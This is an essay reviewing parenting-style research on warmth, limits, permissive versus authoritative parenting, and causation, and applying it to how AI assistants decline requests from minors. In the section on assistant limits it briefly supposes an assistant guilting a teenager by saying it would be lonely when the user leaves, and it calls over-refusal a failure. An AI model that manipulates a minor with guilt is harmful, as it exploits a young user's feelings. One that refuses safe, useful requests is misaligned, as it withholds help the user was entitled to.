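# What parenting-style research implies for how AI assistants should set limits with minors

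## What do parenting styles measure, and what counts as a limit set by an assistant?

A parenting style is the general way a parent raises a child, including how warm the parent is and how much the parent asks of the child. Since the 1960s, psychologists have reported that children do better, on average, when their parents combine high warmth with clear, consistent limits that they explain. Psychologists call this pattern authoritative parenting, and the finding has shaped much of the advice given to parents. It may also help companies that build AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, decide which requests from people under 18 the assistants should turn down and how they should word the refusals. The research rests on particular measurements in particular families, so designers should know what those were before borrowing from it.

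### From single habits to styles

The idea of a parenting style grew out of a failure to link specific parenting practices to children's personalities. In the 1950s Robert Sears, Eleanor Maccoby and Harry Levin interviewed parents in nearly 400 families about how they raised their children, and compared the answers with separate assessments of the children's personalities. Maccoby (1992) recalled in *The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children* that they found so few connections that they published almost nothing about them. Broader descriptions had done better. In the late 1930s Kurt Lewin and his colleagues had shown that groups of schoolchildren under a democratic leader were less hostile, and worked better without supervision, than groups under an autocratic one. Alfred Baldwin's team at the Fels Institute in Ohio then found that the same contrast between homes was associated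 with how well children functioned outside the home. As Maccoby explains in *Middle Childhood in the Context of the Family*, this kind of work rests on the reasoning that the effect of any one thing a parent does depends on everything else the parent does.

Diana Baumrind, a psychologist at Berkeley, gave the idea of parenting styles its lasting form. She studied ordinary families with a child in nursery school, using long interviews, standardized tests, and observation at school and at home. *Child care practices anteceding three patterns of preschool behavior* (Baumrind, 1967) identified three patterns of behavior among the children and then examined what their parents did. A companion study (Baumrind and Black, 1967) found that stable, assertive children tended to have parents who granted independence and talked things over, and also parents who enforced their demands and disciplined consistently.

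The most influential typology in the field started from about a hundred preschool children in California. Macmillan's *Caregiving Styles*, a textbook chapter, describes 100 children, almost all from middle-class European-American homes. A passage from a textbook by Papalia and Olds, reproduced by Townsend Press, gives 95 families. The two figures may come from different studies in the series.

Baumrind described three parenting styles. *Issues and Challenges in Studying Parental Control* (Grolnick and Pomerantz, 2009) reduces the differences between them to three features: firm enforcement of rules, encouragement of independence, and hostility. Authoritative parents enforce rules firmly, encourage independence and show little hostility. Authoritarian parents enforce rules just as firmly, but they discourage independence and are hostile. Permissive parents are as friendly as authoritative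 parents and encourage independence as much, but they enforce little. Authoritative and permissive parents therefore differ only in enforcement in this scheme, which makes comparing them especially relevant to whether a kind adult, or a kind AI assistant, needs to set limits at all.

### The grid of warmth and demands

In 1983 Maccoby and John Martin redefined the three styles using two independent scales. Responsiveness, or warmth, is how accepting and supportive the parent is. Demandingness is how much mature behavior the parent expects, and how consistently. Combining high and low on each scale gives four styles. The fourth, which Baumrind's original scheme lacked, describes parents who are low on both. In *Why parenting matters for children in the 21st century*, a 2020 review for the OECD, Ulferts still calls this the most influential model of parenting styles.

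One household scene can stand for all four. A 14-year-old, who is normally home by ten, wants to stay out with friends until midnight.

| Style | Warmth | Demands | What the parent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | High | High | Asks about the evening, explains that the last bus leaves at ten, and keeps to ten |
| Authoritarian | Low | High | Says "ten o'clock" and will not discuss it |
| Permissive (some studies say indulgent) | High | Low | Wishes the child a good time and sets no hour |
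| Neglectful | Low | Low | Does not know that the child is going out |

Parenting-style categories make families look more distinct than they are. Kuppens and Ceulemans (2018) explain in *Parenting Styles* that researchers commonly assign parents to a style using a cut-off, such as the median score in their sample. A "permissive" parent in a study that uses the median is one who demands less than the median parent in that study, and might count as strict in a different sample. Two parents with nearly the same score can also be assigned different styles. Kuppens and Ceulemans add that Baumrind defined her types on theoretical grounds before she assigned anyone to them, and that her 1971 study excluded families in which the mother and father fell under different types. This raises the question of how much the styles came from her observations and how much from her theory.

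Kuppens and Ceulemans collected questionnaires from both parents in 527 Flemish families with a child aged 8 to 10. They then ran a cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar scores without setting any types in advance. Two of the four resulting groups were versions of authoritative parenting, one was authoritarian and one was uninvolved. None was permissive. Earlier studies of this kind have generally found three or four groups that resemble the classic styles, so one Flemish sample is not enough to dismiss the permissive type. But it is a good reason to check, for any claim about permissive parenting, how many permissive parents the researchers studied.

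### Styles and practices

Nancy Darling and Laurence Steinberg drew a further distinction in 1993 that matters for software. A practice is a particular act, such as going to a parents' evening, checking homework or taking away a phone. A style is the set of attitudes that these acts together convey to the child. These attitudes "create an emotional climate in which the parents' behaviours are expressed" (Darling and Steinberg, quoted in Kauser, 2017, *Perceived Parenting Styles and Juvenile Delinquency in Pakistan*).

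On this view, the emotional climate changes the effect of a practice. A teenager may take a ten o'clock curfew as care if the parent has been interested and fair for 14 years, but as one more order if the parent is cold. Darling and Steinberg therefore wanted researchers to measure style and practice separately, and to ask how the style alters the practice's effect.

Most of the well-known findings are about parenting styles, but the people who design an assistant mostly write practices, such as when to decline, when to answer and when to add a helpline number. An assistant's tone over many conversations is perhaps the closest thing it has to a style, but a finding about a parent's overall manner may not apply to the wording of a single refusal.

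### Kinds of control

The "demands" side of the grid has a larger problem, because it doesn't distinguish between the very different ways parents can hold a child to a rule. Grolnick and Pomerantz cite a 1979 review that found more than 15 labels for parental control in about 220 studies, from "demanding" to "hostile". Some of these labels describe guidance and others describe bullying. They propose keeping the word "control" for pressure, intrusion and domination, and calling the guiding kind "structure". The curfew example shows why their reasoning is persuasive. In each of the following versions, the child has to be home at ten.

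Structure means clear expectations, stated in advance and applied consistently. For example, a parent names a curfew before the weekend, keeps it at the same hour as last week, and has told the child that coming in late means staying in next Friday. Skinner, Johnson and Snyder (2005) define structure by clear and consistent expectations and limits. Studies of parents often measure it as "behavioural control".

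Under harsh control, the parent enforces the ten o'clock curfew with threats, shouting or physical punishment. The child comes home on time because they fear the same treatment they got the last time they were late.

A parent who exerts psychological control uses guilt, shame and the withdrawal of affection to influence the child. For example, the parent might say that a loving daughter would not want to go out at all, or stop speaking to her until Sunday. An observer listening only for shouting could miss it, because the parent may never raise their voice.

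Autonomy support means giving reasons, offering choices and taking the child's view seriously, including while keeping a limit. A parent with a ten o'clock curfew might ask what happens between ten and midnight, explain about the bus, and offer to have the friends over instead. Autonomy support is easy to confuse with permissiveness because both involve listening to the child, but an autonomy-supportive parent can keep the curfew that a permissive parent would drop. In principle, structure and autonomy support are separate scales, and a parent can be high on both.

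A study that recorded only the hour would score all these homes the same. Something similar happened in the interpretation of a 1990 study by Baldwin, Baldwin and Cole, which measured both how many rules parents set and how much say the children had in them. Having many rules was associated with better psychological functioning only among children at high risk, while having a say was associated with it among children at both high and low risk. Baldwin, Baldwin and Cole concluded that "restrictive authoritarian" families succeed in dangerous surroundings. Grolnick and Pomerantz, revisiting the study, object that the benefit was associated with the number of rules, and that domination was associated with worse functioning in both groups.

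Even measures of structure may be misleading. Many studies measure behavioural control by how much parents know about where their children are and what they do. But as Grolnick and Pomerantz note, Kerr and Stattin showed in 2000 that this knowledge comes from what children choose to tell their parents. A high score may therefore reflect how much a teenager shares at least as much as how closely a parent keeps watch.

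"Under 18" also covers people who live under quite different arrangements at home. Maccoby describes a survey of young people aged 12 to 17 about who makes decisions such as how late they stay out. With age, more of them said that they decided alone and fewer said that their parents did, while the share who decided jointly with their parents stayed about the same. For the years before adolescence, she suggests a stage of "coregulation", in which parents keep general oversight while children manage themselves from moment to moment.

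### What a correlation means

Parenting researchers report most of their results as a correlation coefficient, r, which shows how closely two measurements are related across a group of people. To compute it, they restate each score as its distance from the group's average in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), multiply each family's two scores, and average the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. A value of 0 means the two measurements have no straight-line relation, 1 means they rise together along an exact straight line, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

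Suppose researchers rate 200 parents for warmth and their children for good behavior, and split both lists at the middle. If r is 0, about 50 of the 100 children with the warmer parents will be in the better-behaved half. If r is 0.1, about 53 will be, and if r is 0.3, about 60 will be. These figures assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Squaring r gives the share of the variation between children that it corresponds to, which is 1% for an r of 0.1 and 9% for an r of 0.3.

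Correlations between parenting styles and children's behavior are mostly small, nearer to 0.1 than to a size anyone would notice in a single family. A correlation of 0.1 is too weak to predict how one child will turn out. It might still be worth acting on across millions of children if the parenting causes the difference, which a correlation cannot show.

Flemish mothers who set more rules also used more ordinary discipline, such as taking away something nice or giving a chore (r = 0.32), but slightly less harsh punishment, such as slapping or shaking (r = −0.14). Mothers who used more ordinary discipline also used somewhat more harsh punishment (r = 0.22). A single score for "control" would therefore combine behaviors that are only weakly correlated and, in the case of rules and harsh punishment, negatively correlated.

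### The limits an assistant can set

For an assistant, a limit is anything it will not do, or will do only in part, for a given user, together with how it says so. The last clause belongs in the definition because, as with the curfew, the same restriction can reach a young person in very different forms. A refusal, meaning a reply that declines a request in whole or in part, is the most familiar limit, but there are several others. With a 14-year-old, an assistant can:

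- refuse outright, for instance when the user asks how to buy vapes without proof of age;
- give a partial answer, and explain what alcohol does to the body while leaving out how to hide drinking from a parent;
- redirect the user to a safer aim, so that a request for a crash diet becomes a conversation about eating enough for football training;
- guide instead of handing over a finished answer, and comment on the user's own draft where the user wanted a complete essay;
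- limit the relationship it will play, by declining to act as a girlfriend or boyfriend, or by avoiding a relational style, which is a way of talking that presents the assistant as a caring companion ("I am here for you");
- suggest or impose a break after a long session;
- refer the user to an adult, such as a parent, a school counselor or a crisis line, when the user mentions self-harm.

Some of these limits burden the user more than others. A break takes some time, but an outright refusal may deprive a young person of the only sensible answer they were likely to get that evening. Refusing a request that would have been safe and useful to answer is an over-refusal, which is itself a failure, however politely the assistant words it.

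They also differ in how much they resemble anything a parent does. Comments on a draft are close to what a good parent does with homework, and the break is roughly like a curfew. An assistant cannot slap anyone or keep anyone in on Friday, so it cannot use the physical forms of harsh control. It can still use psychological control, because it can cause guilt and shame with words alone. If an assistant answered a goodbye by saying how lonely it would be, it would be doing much the same thing as the sighing parent.

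### What has to hold before the findings can guide design

To get from the nursery schools of California to the wording of a refusal, a designer needs three separate things to be true.

Children of authoritative parents must do better in samples larger and more varied than Baumrind's, and with measures that distinguish structure from bullying. Plausible links between parents and children do not always turn up, and Sears, Maccoby and Levin looked for such links and found none.

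The link between authoritative parenting and good behavior also has to be causal. Perhaps an easygoing 14-year-old makes it easy to be a warm and reasonable parent, while a defiant one wears the parents down until they shout or give up. If that explained the whole pattern, the authoritative style would be a result of good behavior, and we would have no reason to expect an assistant that copied it to improve behavior.

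For the research to apply to assistants, limits must also help for reasons that don't depend on a parent. A limit might help because the child loves the person who sets it, or because that person can enforce it and will remain in the child's life. An assistant has little or none of this. But a limit might also help because it is predictable and comes with a reason the child can accept, and an assistant can supply both. Lewin's democratic leaders were not the children's parents, which is mildly encouraging, but they were adults in the same room as the children.

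## How strong is the evidence for authoritative parenting and against permissive parenting?

Since Baumrind's first papers, researchers have published well over a thousand studies relating parents' behavior to how their children are doing. On average, children of authoritative parents do slightly better than other children. The evidence against permissive parenting is weaker, and much of it depends on which families a researcher classifies as permissive.

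### What the large reviews found

The best summaries of the evidence are meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. The psychologist Martin Pinquart has carried out some of the largest. *Associations of parenting dimensions and styles with externalizing problems of children* (2017) covers 1,435 studies of externalizing problems, which are outward behavior problems such as aggression, rule-breaking and delinquency.

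Children of authoritative parents had fewer of these problems, but Pinquart calls the associations "very small to small". Pinquart describes the results for warmth, behavioural control and autonomy granting (letting children make their own choices) the same way. Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.1 small and one of about 0.3 medium. Authoritarian, permissive and neglectful parenting were all associated with more problems. Harsh control and psychological control had the strongest associations in the review, stronger than any of the four styles.

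The evidence against shaming is stronger than the evidence that one more rule would help. An assistant can avoid shaming a 14-year-old whether or not it declines a request.

*Associations of Parenting Styles and Dimensions with Academic Achievement in Children* (Pinquart, 2015) combined 308 studies of school achievement, covering 362,155 young people with an average age of 13. Some studies used grades and others used standardized tests, and the set included unpublished dissertations and work in languages other than English. Pinquart converted each correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose random error depends almost entirely on sample size, then took the weighted average and converted it back to a correlation. The method allows the true correlation to differ from study to study, so an average may conceal real differences between groups of families.

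Authoritative parenting correlated with achievement at 0.17. The correlation was 0.14 for warmth alone and 0.11 each for behavioural control and autonomy granting. Harsh control (−0.16) and psychological control (−0.11) correlated negatively with achievement.

The advantage of authoritative parenting is clearest for self-esteem. Across 116 studies, the average correlation between authoritative parenting and self-esteem is 0.26 (95% CI 0.24 to 0.29). Authoritarian and neglectful parenting each have a correlation of −0.18 with self-esteem.

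| Style | Externalizing problems (1,435 studies) | School achievement (308 studies) | Self-esteem (116 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Fewer, "very small to small" | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Authoritarian | More | −0.09 | −0.18 |
| Permissive | More | −0.05 | 0.07 where the definition includes high warmth |
| Neglectful | More | −0.15 | −0.18 |

The study counts are for each review as a whole, and fewer studies measured any one style.

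### What a correlation of 0.26 looks like

The correlation of 0.26 between authoritative parenting and self-esteem is the largest in the table. Squaring it gives 0.068, so authoritative parenting is associated with about 7% of the variation in self-esteem between children. The rest is associated with other factors, including temperament, friends, luck and errors in the questionnaires.

Suppose 100 teenagers have authoritative parents and 100 don't. A common shortcut for estimating how many in each group have above-median self-esteem is to add half the correlation to 50% for the first group and subtract it for the second, which gives about 63 and 37. This treats both measurements as yes-or-no categories. If both are bell-shaped scores split at the median, as in the previous section's example, the figures are about 58 and 42. Either way, a large minority of the teenagers with authoritative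 parents have below-median self-esteem.

Pinquart compares the school results with other influences on achievement. Parents' involvement in schooling, such as talking with the child about school, correlates with achievement at about 0.2 in earlier meta-analyses, and parents' expectations of how far the child will go correlate at up to 0.40. Students' own belief that they can do the work correlates at 0.31. Pinquart rejects an earlier review's claim that parenting styles are among the most important factors in achievement. The comparison is mildly encouraging for people who design assistants, since they mostly write specific practices, and these seem to matter more than a general manner, at least in schooling.

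The averages have been fairly stable as evidence has accumulated. An unpublished 2001 meta-analysis put authoritative parenting at 0.20, based on 22 results, and permissive parenting at −0.08, based on 16. Pinquart's estimates were 0.17, based on 162 results, and −0.05, based on 128.

The results for limits are less settled. Behavioural control correlated with achievement at 0.12 when children described their parents, 0.03 when parents described themselves, and 0.26 in the eight results that relied on an outside observer. Observers may see something that questionnaires miss, but eight results are not many. The correlation was also higher in published studies (0.12) than in unpublished ones (0.06), which suggests that journals have been more likely to publish studies in which control looked helpful.

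### Two meanings of "permissive"

A correlation of −0.05 between permissive parenting and school achievement is close to zero. If children were split into two equal groups by how permissive their parents are, and scores followed a bell curve, about 48 of every 100 children in the more permissive group would be in the upper half for achievement, compared with 52 of every 100 in the other group. In the studies that gave evidence that their parenting questionnaire was valid, the correlation was −0.02, which is not distinguishable from zero.

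When a study sorts families into four types, the correlation for permissive parenting compares permissive homes with all the others together, including neglectful ones. A correlation near zero puts permissive families somewhere in the middle, so it does not show that they do as well as authoritative ones.

The label "permissive" is also a problem, because Baumrind's original scheme had no neglectful type. A researcher who followed it closely could count a warm, lenient father and an indifferent one as equally permissive. In 1991 Susie Lamborn, Nina Mounts, Laurence Steinberg and Sanford Dornbusch objected that most researchers who tested the scheme had overlooked how much lenient parents differ in warmth, as Martínez, Cruise and colleagues report in *English Validation of the Parental Socialization Scale* (2017). Lamborn's team separated indulgent homes from neglectful ones using two scores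 from adolescents' ratings of their parents, one for acceptance and involvement and one for strictness and supervision.

Teenagers from the indulgent homes had strong self-confidence, but they were less engaged with school and misbehaved more there, according to the summary of this American research in *Self and Nature* by Queiroz, Garcia and colleagues (2020). Climent-Galarza, Alcaide and colleagues (2022) add in *Parental Socialization, Delinquency during Adolescence and Adjustment in Adolescents and Adult Children* that these teenagers used drugs or alcohol more often. Both groups of researchers dispute that strictness is always needed, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

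The self-esteem findings also depend on how studies define permissive parenting. When studies define it as low control together with high warmth, it correlates with slightly higher self-esteem (0.07, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.12). Studies that define it by low control alone do not show this advantage.

Some of the same confusion probably affects the school figures. Pinquart's studies of parenting styles most often used the Parental Authority Questionnaire, which follows Baumrind's three types. Martínez and colleagues point out that those types do not distinguish indulgent parents from neglectful ones. Some of the −0.05 for permissive parenting may therefore reflect neglect.

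### Permissive parents in Germany

Germany's national health survey, KiGGS, includes enough permissive parents to examine the question properly. Azman, Mauz and colleagues (*Associations between Parenting Style and Mental Health in Children and Adolescents*, 2021) analyzed answers from about 4,100 young people aged 11 to 17 who described their mothers, and about 3,500 who described their fathers. The questionnaire covered warmth and support, rules and control, and psychological pressure, such as demanding that the child do better at school than others. The parents separately rated the child's emotional problems, conduct problems, hyperactivity and trouble with peers, which add up to a score from 0 to 40, with higher scores meaning more difficulties.

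Azman and colleagues sorted the parents by cluster analysis. The permissive group was slightly warmer than average, set few rules and applied little pressure. It contained about a quarter of the mothers, whereas the Flemish analysis by Kuppens and Ceulemans found no permissive group.

| Mother's style | Share of young people | Average difficulties score |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 38.9% | 6.69 |
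| Permissive | 25.8% | 6.14 |
| Emotionally distant (little warmth, few rules) | 17.5% | 8.60 |
| Demanding and controlling | 17.8% | 9.19 |

Children of permissive mothers had slightly fewer difficulties than children of authoritative ones. When Azman and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, social position, migration and family structure, the gap shrank to about a quarter of a point and was no longer statistically significant. The gaps for the two colder styles stayed at about two points or more. Results for fathers were similar.

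These figures also show how much the definition matters. If a researcher had asked only about rules and called every mother with few rules permissive, the permissive mothers, who were warm and lenient, would have been grouped with the emotionally distant ones. The combined group's average score would have been 7.13, which is worse than the authoritative average of 6.69, and the warm, lenient mothers would have been blamed for the distant mothers' results.

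These children's scores differ far more by their mothers' warmth than by rules. The average is 6.47 for the two warmer styles and 8.90 for the two colder ones, compared with 7.13 for the two styles with few rules and 7.47 for the two with many. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of rules, because the demanding and controlling mothers also applied a lot of psychological pressure, which may have raised their children's scores.

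KiGGS has other weaknesses as a defense of permissive parenting. The total score combines emotional difficulties with misbehavior, so a child who becomes happier but breaks more rules could have the same total as before. Azman and colleagues also warn that permissive parents may judge their children's behavior differently than stricter parents do. For example, a father who doesn't mind a slammed door may not report it.

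Age could also matter. Azman and colleagues note that the studies linking permissive parenting with externalizing problems covered children aged 3 to 13, while the favorable results come from those aged 11 and over. They suggest that younger children react badly to a lack of rules, and that adolescents benefit from the room to develop. Alternatively, many of the lenient parents may have been stricter earlier. Among boys aged 11 to 13, 16% had a permissive mother, compared with 29% of those aged 14 to 17. A mother who sets few rules for a reliable 16-year-old may have set plenty when he was eight, and a one-time survey cannot show whether he is still benefiting from those earlier rules.

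### The case for indulgent parenting

Since at least 2009, Fernando García, Enrique Gracia and their colleagues in Spain have argued that permissive parents, whom they call indulgent, do as well as authoritative ones, and better on some measures. Their evidence now covers several countries and should be taken seriously.

Much of the evidence concerns how people feel about themselves. In *Raising Children with Poor School Performance*, Garcia and Serra (2019) surveyed 2,069 Spaniards aged 12 to 75, asking the adults to recall how their parents had treated them as adolescents. People from indulgent and authoritative homes had similar self-esteem in their studies or work and within the family, but those from indulgent homes had higher emotional self-esteem and were less nervous, less hostile and more stable in mood. People from authoritarian and neglectful homes generally did worst. Queiroz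 and colleagues found that, among 308 Spanish teenagers, those from warm homes had higher self-esteem, whether or not their parents were strict.

The pattern also appears outside Spain. Martínez and colleagues cite research in Brazil and Peru in which teenagers from indulgent homes did at least as well as those from authoritative homes. In *Do We Know Enough about Negative Parenting?* (2024), Chen, Garcia and colleagues studied 1,282 adolescents and young adults in China, where one might expect strictness to be more welcome. Indulgent and authoritative parenting were both associated with good self-esteem. Authoritative parenting had an advantage only in how adolescents rated themselves as students.

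Lamborn and her colleagues had also found confident teenagers in indulgent homes. The main worry about these homes, however, has been behavior, and the evidence on behavior is thinner and more mixed.

Climent-Galarza and colleagues asked 2,125 Spaniards about eight kinds of delinquency during adolescence, such as stealing from shops and damaging strangers' cars. People from indulgent and authoritative homes reported the least. This counts against the view that warm parents need to be strict to keep children out of trouble. But the participants aged 60 and over were recalling things they had done, in many cases more than 50 years earlier, and may have forgotten some of them.

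The newest study, *Parenting Across European Cultures* (García-Perales, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), has better data on achievement because it uses school records. It covered 395 teenagers in Germany and 331 in Spain. In Spain, the average grade on a ten-point scale was 5.81 for teenagers from indulgent homes and 5.83 for those from authoritative homes. In Germany, the averages were 5.59 and 5.34. Spanish teenagers from indulgent homes also thought better of themselves as students than those from any other kind of home.

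Substance use followed a different pattern. The teenagers rated how often they used alcohol, tobacco, marijuana and other drugs, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). In Spain the average was lowest in authoritative homes, at 1.27. In indulgent homes it was 1.47, about the same as the 1.44 in neglectful homes. In Germany the indulgent and authoritative averages were almost equal, at 1.42 and 1.46. The Spanish results look rather like the American ones from 1991. In both, teenagers from indulgent homes were confident and did well enough in class, but used these substances somewhat more than teenagers from authoritative homes.

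### What the strictness scale counts

García-Perales and colleagues, like much of the earlier Spanish research, measured parenting with a questionnaire called the ESPA29. Martínez and colleagues describe how it works. It presents a young person with 29 everyday situations. In 13 of them the child has followed a family rule, and in the other 16 the child has broken one, for example by going out without asking anyone for permission. For each broken rule, the young person says how often each parent would:

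- talk to me
- act as if it's all the same to them
- scold me
- hit me
- take something away from me

The strictness score averages scolding, hitting and taking things away. Talking to the child about the broken rule counts towards warmth, as does showing affection when the child behaves well. The strictness score doesn't measure whether parents have clear rules, announce them beforehand or keep to them.

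Suppose a mother and her son have agreed on a ten o'clock curfew. Each time he is late, she sits him down, explains the reason again, and keeps the curfew at ten. She never shouts and rarely punishes. Most people would call her authoritative, and she would fit the definitions that Baumrind's successors use. But the ESPA29 would probably classify her as indulgent, while a father who has no settled rules but shouts whenever he is annoyed would score as strict.

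*Aggressiveness in Adopted and Non-Adopted Teens* gives the same score a more revealing name, "Coercion/Imposition", and divides it into verbal coercion, physical coercion and deprivation. *Parenting Styles, Internalization of Values and Self-Esteem* uses the scale in Spain, Portugal and Brazil, and *A Third Emerging Stage for the Current Digital Society?* uses it in Spain, the United States, Germany and Brazil.

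A high strictness score mostly reflects scolding and lost privileges rather than hitting. Martínez and colleagues questioned 911 American teenagers, and the average for hitting by mothers was 1.06 on a scale where 1 means never. Taking things away averaged 1.54 and scolding 1.99, and both varied much more from family to family than hitting did. The strictness scale is therefore closer to a measure of harshness than of structure, though not purely one, because a lost privilege can be part of a fair system of rules if the child knew about it beforehand.

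On the ESPA29, both "authoritative" and "indulgent" parents are warm and talk things over, but authoritative parents also scold and punish more than most, while indulgent parents do so less. When children of indulgent parents do as well or better, the natural conclusion is that scolding and punishment add little to warmth and reasoning. This agrees with Pinquart's finding that harsh control has one of the strongest associations with behavior problems. The comparison provides very little evidence about children who have no clear limits.

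But not all the evidence comes from the ESPA29. Garcia and Serra, Queiroz and colleagues, Climent-Galarza and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all used a different measure, the Parental Control Scale. Several of its items are about rules, such as whether parents make sure the child knows exactly what is and isn't allowed, and whether they believe in having a lot of rules and sticking to them. With this scale, too, indulgent homes did as well as authoritative ones on most outcomes.

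But the second scale measures intrusive control as well as structure. According to Climent-Galarza and colleagues, it also includes whether parents want to control anything the child does and whether they insist that things be done their way. A parent can therefore score high by setting clear limits or by being overbearing. If clear limits help and overbearing control hurts, the two effects could cancel out in the combined score, and strictness would appear to have no benefit.

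Another problem is that these studies split their samples at the median, so "indulgent" is only a relative label. In the sample of Climent-Galarza and colleagues, indulgent parents averaged about 2.2 per item on strictness and authoritative parents about 3.1, on a scale from 1 ("almost never true") to 4 ("almost always true"). Parents with no rules would score close to 1, so the indulgent parents did have rules, but they had fewer than the authoritative parents or enforced them less firmly.

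The evidence is also less varied than you would expect from the number of countries. Researchers at the University of Valencia helped conduct most of these studies, and the participants usually rated both their parents and themselves. Unhappy people may remember their parents as stricter than they were. The Spanish samples consist of two-parent families, and in several of them all four grandparents had to be Spanish. These limitations don't make the findings wrong, but replications by unconnected teams, with someone else reporting on the child's behavior, would add more than another survey of the same kind.

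### Warmth without limits

The Spanish research shows that, contrary to a popular idea, warm parents don't have to be stern for their children to turn out well. Young people with warm, fairly lenient parents generally think well of themselves, and in Germany their parents report no more difficulties than authoritative parents do. Warmth seems to matter more than strictness for self-esteem.

The evidence on conduct is less certain. In Pinquart's 2017 review, permissive parenting is associated with more externalizing problems, and in the American studies, indulgent homes are associated with more drug use and more trouble at school. The Spanish delinquency results are the opposite. But García-Perales and colleagues, whose own findings are fairly favorable to indulgent parents, acknowledge that recent research still links low demands with poorer self-control and more risk-taking. Clear limits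 probably improve behavior somewhat, beyond the effect of warmth. The average benefit is likely small, and current scales are too crude to measure its size.

A better test would compare equally warm families and measure clear rules separately from scolding, pressure and punishment. It would also need some families with hardly any limits, and these studies include very few. Most of their "permissive" parents set fewer rules than average or enforce them gently. An assistant that was friendly to a 14-year-old and never declined anything would be more permissive than almost any of these parents, so their children's good results are no evidence that such an assistant would be safe.

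## Do parenting styles cause the outcomes?

Children of authoritative parents could do better than others even if the parenting made no difference. Easygoing children may lead their parents to be more reasonable, teenagers who tell their parents a lot can make them look vigilant, and parents pass on genes as well as setting rules. Each of these explanations has good evidence. Even so, when researchers have trained randomly chosen parents to behave differently, the children's behavior has usually improved.

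### How children affect their parents

In 1986, Anderson, Lytton and Romney studied mothers of boys with and without serious conduct problems. Each mother spent time with her own son and with other mothers' sons from both groups. Both groups of mothers gave more orders and more negative responses to the boys with conduct problems. An observer who saw a mother only with one of these boys might call her authoritarian, but might change that judgment after seeing her with a boy who didn't have conduct problems.

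Surveys that follow families over time also suggest that adolescents influence how their parents treat them. In 2012, Margaret Kerr, Håkan Stattin and Metin Özdemir published the most direct challenge to research on parenting styles, based on 978 Swedish adolescents questioned twice, two years apart. How well the adolescents were doing at the start predicted changes in authoritative and neglectful parenting more reliably than those styles predicted changes in the adolescents. *Directions of Effects between Adolescent Psychopathic Traits and Parental Behavior* (2012) covers 875 young people, aged 13 to 15 at the start, over four years. Traits such as callousness predicted later changes in every parental behavior studied, at nearly every interval, while the parents' behavior predicted the traits only inconsistently. Both studies relied on adolescents' descriptions of their parents, which may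 change even when the parents' behavior does not.

*Parenting and Self-Control Across Early to Late Adolescence* (Li, Willems and colleagues, 2019), the largest summary, combined 191 articles covering 164,459 people aged 10 to 22. Parenting correlated with later self-control (0.157) about as strongly as self-control correlated with later parenting (0.155). When both were measured at the same time, the correlation was 0.204.

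Correlations like these can arise even if parents and children don't influence each other at all, so they don't show that the influence is equal. Suppose one family is calm every year and another is chaotic every year, for reasons that never change. Parenting this year will then predict self-control next year, and self-control this year will predict parenting next year, about equally well.

A parent can affect a child even if the child also affects the parent. For example, a father shouts, his son swears and slams the door, and the father shouts sooner the next time. Psychologists call this a coercive cycle, and it takes both people to keep it going. In *Changing Family Dynamics Through Childhood*, harsh parenting at age 3 predicted more externalizing problems at age 5, and those problems predicted harsher parenting at age 7. Pinquart's review of externalizing problems also found influence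 in both directions.

### What teenagers choose to tell

Many studies measure behavioural control by how much parents know about their children's whereabouts. Stattin and Kerr (2000) surveyed 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents for *Parental Monitoring* and found that this knowledge came mainly from the children themselves. What the teenagers told their parents was also more closely linked to delinquency than the parents' questions or rules were. A girl who has been shoplifting, for example, has a reason not to tell her parents where she was. They then know less because she misbehaved, and researchers using this measure would count them as lax.

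This problem affects the research on parenting styles. Kerr, Stattin and Özdemir found in 2012 that including questions about parents' knowledge in measures of behavioural control made control look more strongly linked to good adjustment than it was. They suspected that many of the best-known studies of parenting styles had overstated their results for this reason.

The reinterpretation has had critics. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, point out that Stattin and Kerr described the teenagers' disclosure as voluntary but asked only one question about willingness. They also cite American research in which mothers' questions preceded a fall in delinquency among young adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised.

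A more serious objection is that parents may influence whether a teenager talks to them. In *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior*, Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006) argued that it was premature to conclude that parents have little influence. In their sample of older high-school students, those whose parents were responsive, set clear expectations and used little psychological control told their parents more. Parenting had no direct link to problem behavior, so any effect it had probably came from changing what the students were willing to say. If a girl admits to drinking at a party and her father yells at her, he will probably hear less about the next party. An assistant depends on disclosure even more than a father does, because it has little information about a user beyond what the user types.

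### Genes that parents and children share

A quick-tempered mother may shout at her son and may also have passed on genes that make him quick to hit. The shouting would then predict the hitting even if it had no effect on him. In a 1995 article and her book *The Nurture Assumption* (1998), the psychologist Judith Rich Harris argued that most parenting research ignored heredity, and that siblings who grow up in the same home are hardly more alike in adult personality than their genes would predict. She believed that children learn how to behave outside the home mainly from other children.

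The numbers for this argument come mainly from twin studies. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Researchers use h² for the share of variation associated with genes and c² for the share associated with growing up in the same home. The correlation between identical twins is roughly h² + c², and the correlation between fraternal twins is roughly ½h² + c². If identical twins correlated at 0.6 on a measure of aggression and fraternal twins at 0.4, h² would be 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, and c² would be 0.2. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies, covering more than 17,000 traits, and found that h² averaged 49% and c² averaged 17%.

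Twin studies also show that parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, which suggests that children's genes influence the parenting they receive. Reut Avinun and Ariel Knafo pooled 32 such studies in 2014 and estimated that children's genes account for 23% of the variation in parenting. Adoption studies also support this influence. Xiaojia Ge and colleagues reported in 1996 that adoptive parents were harsher with children whose biological parents had a history of antisocial behavior or drug misuse. The adoptive parents were not genetically related to these children, so they were probably reacting to how the children behaved.

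Harris's argument is strong against studies that simply correlate parents' behavior with their own children's. It is weaker against the idea that parenting matters, because c² measures only the influences that make siblings alike. If a curfew makes one brother calmer and the other more rebellious, the parents have affected both, but c² does not include that effect.

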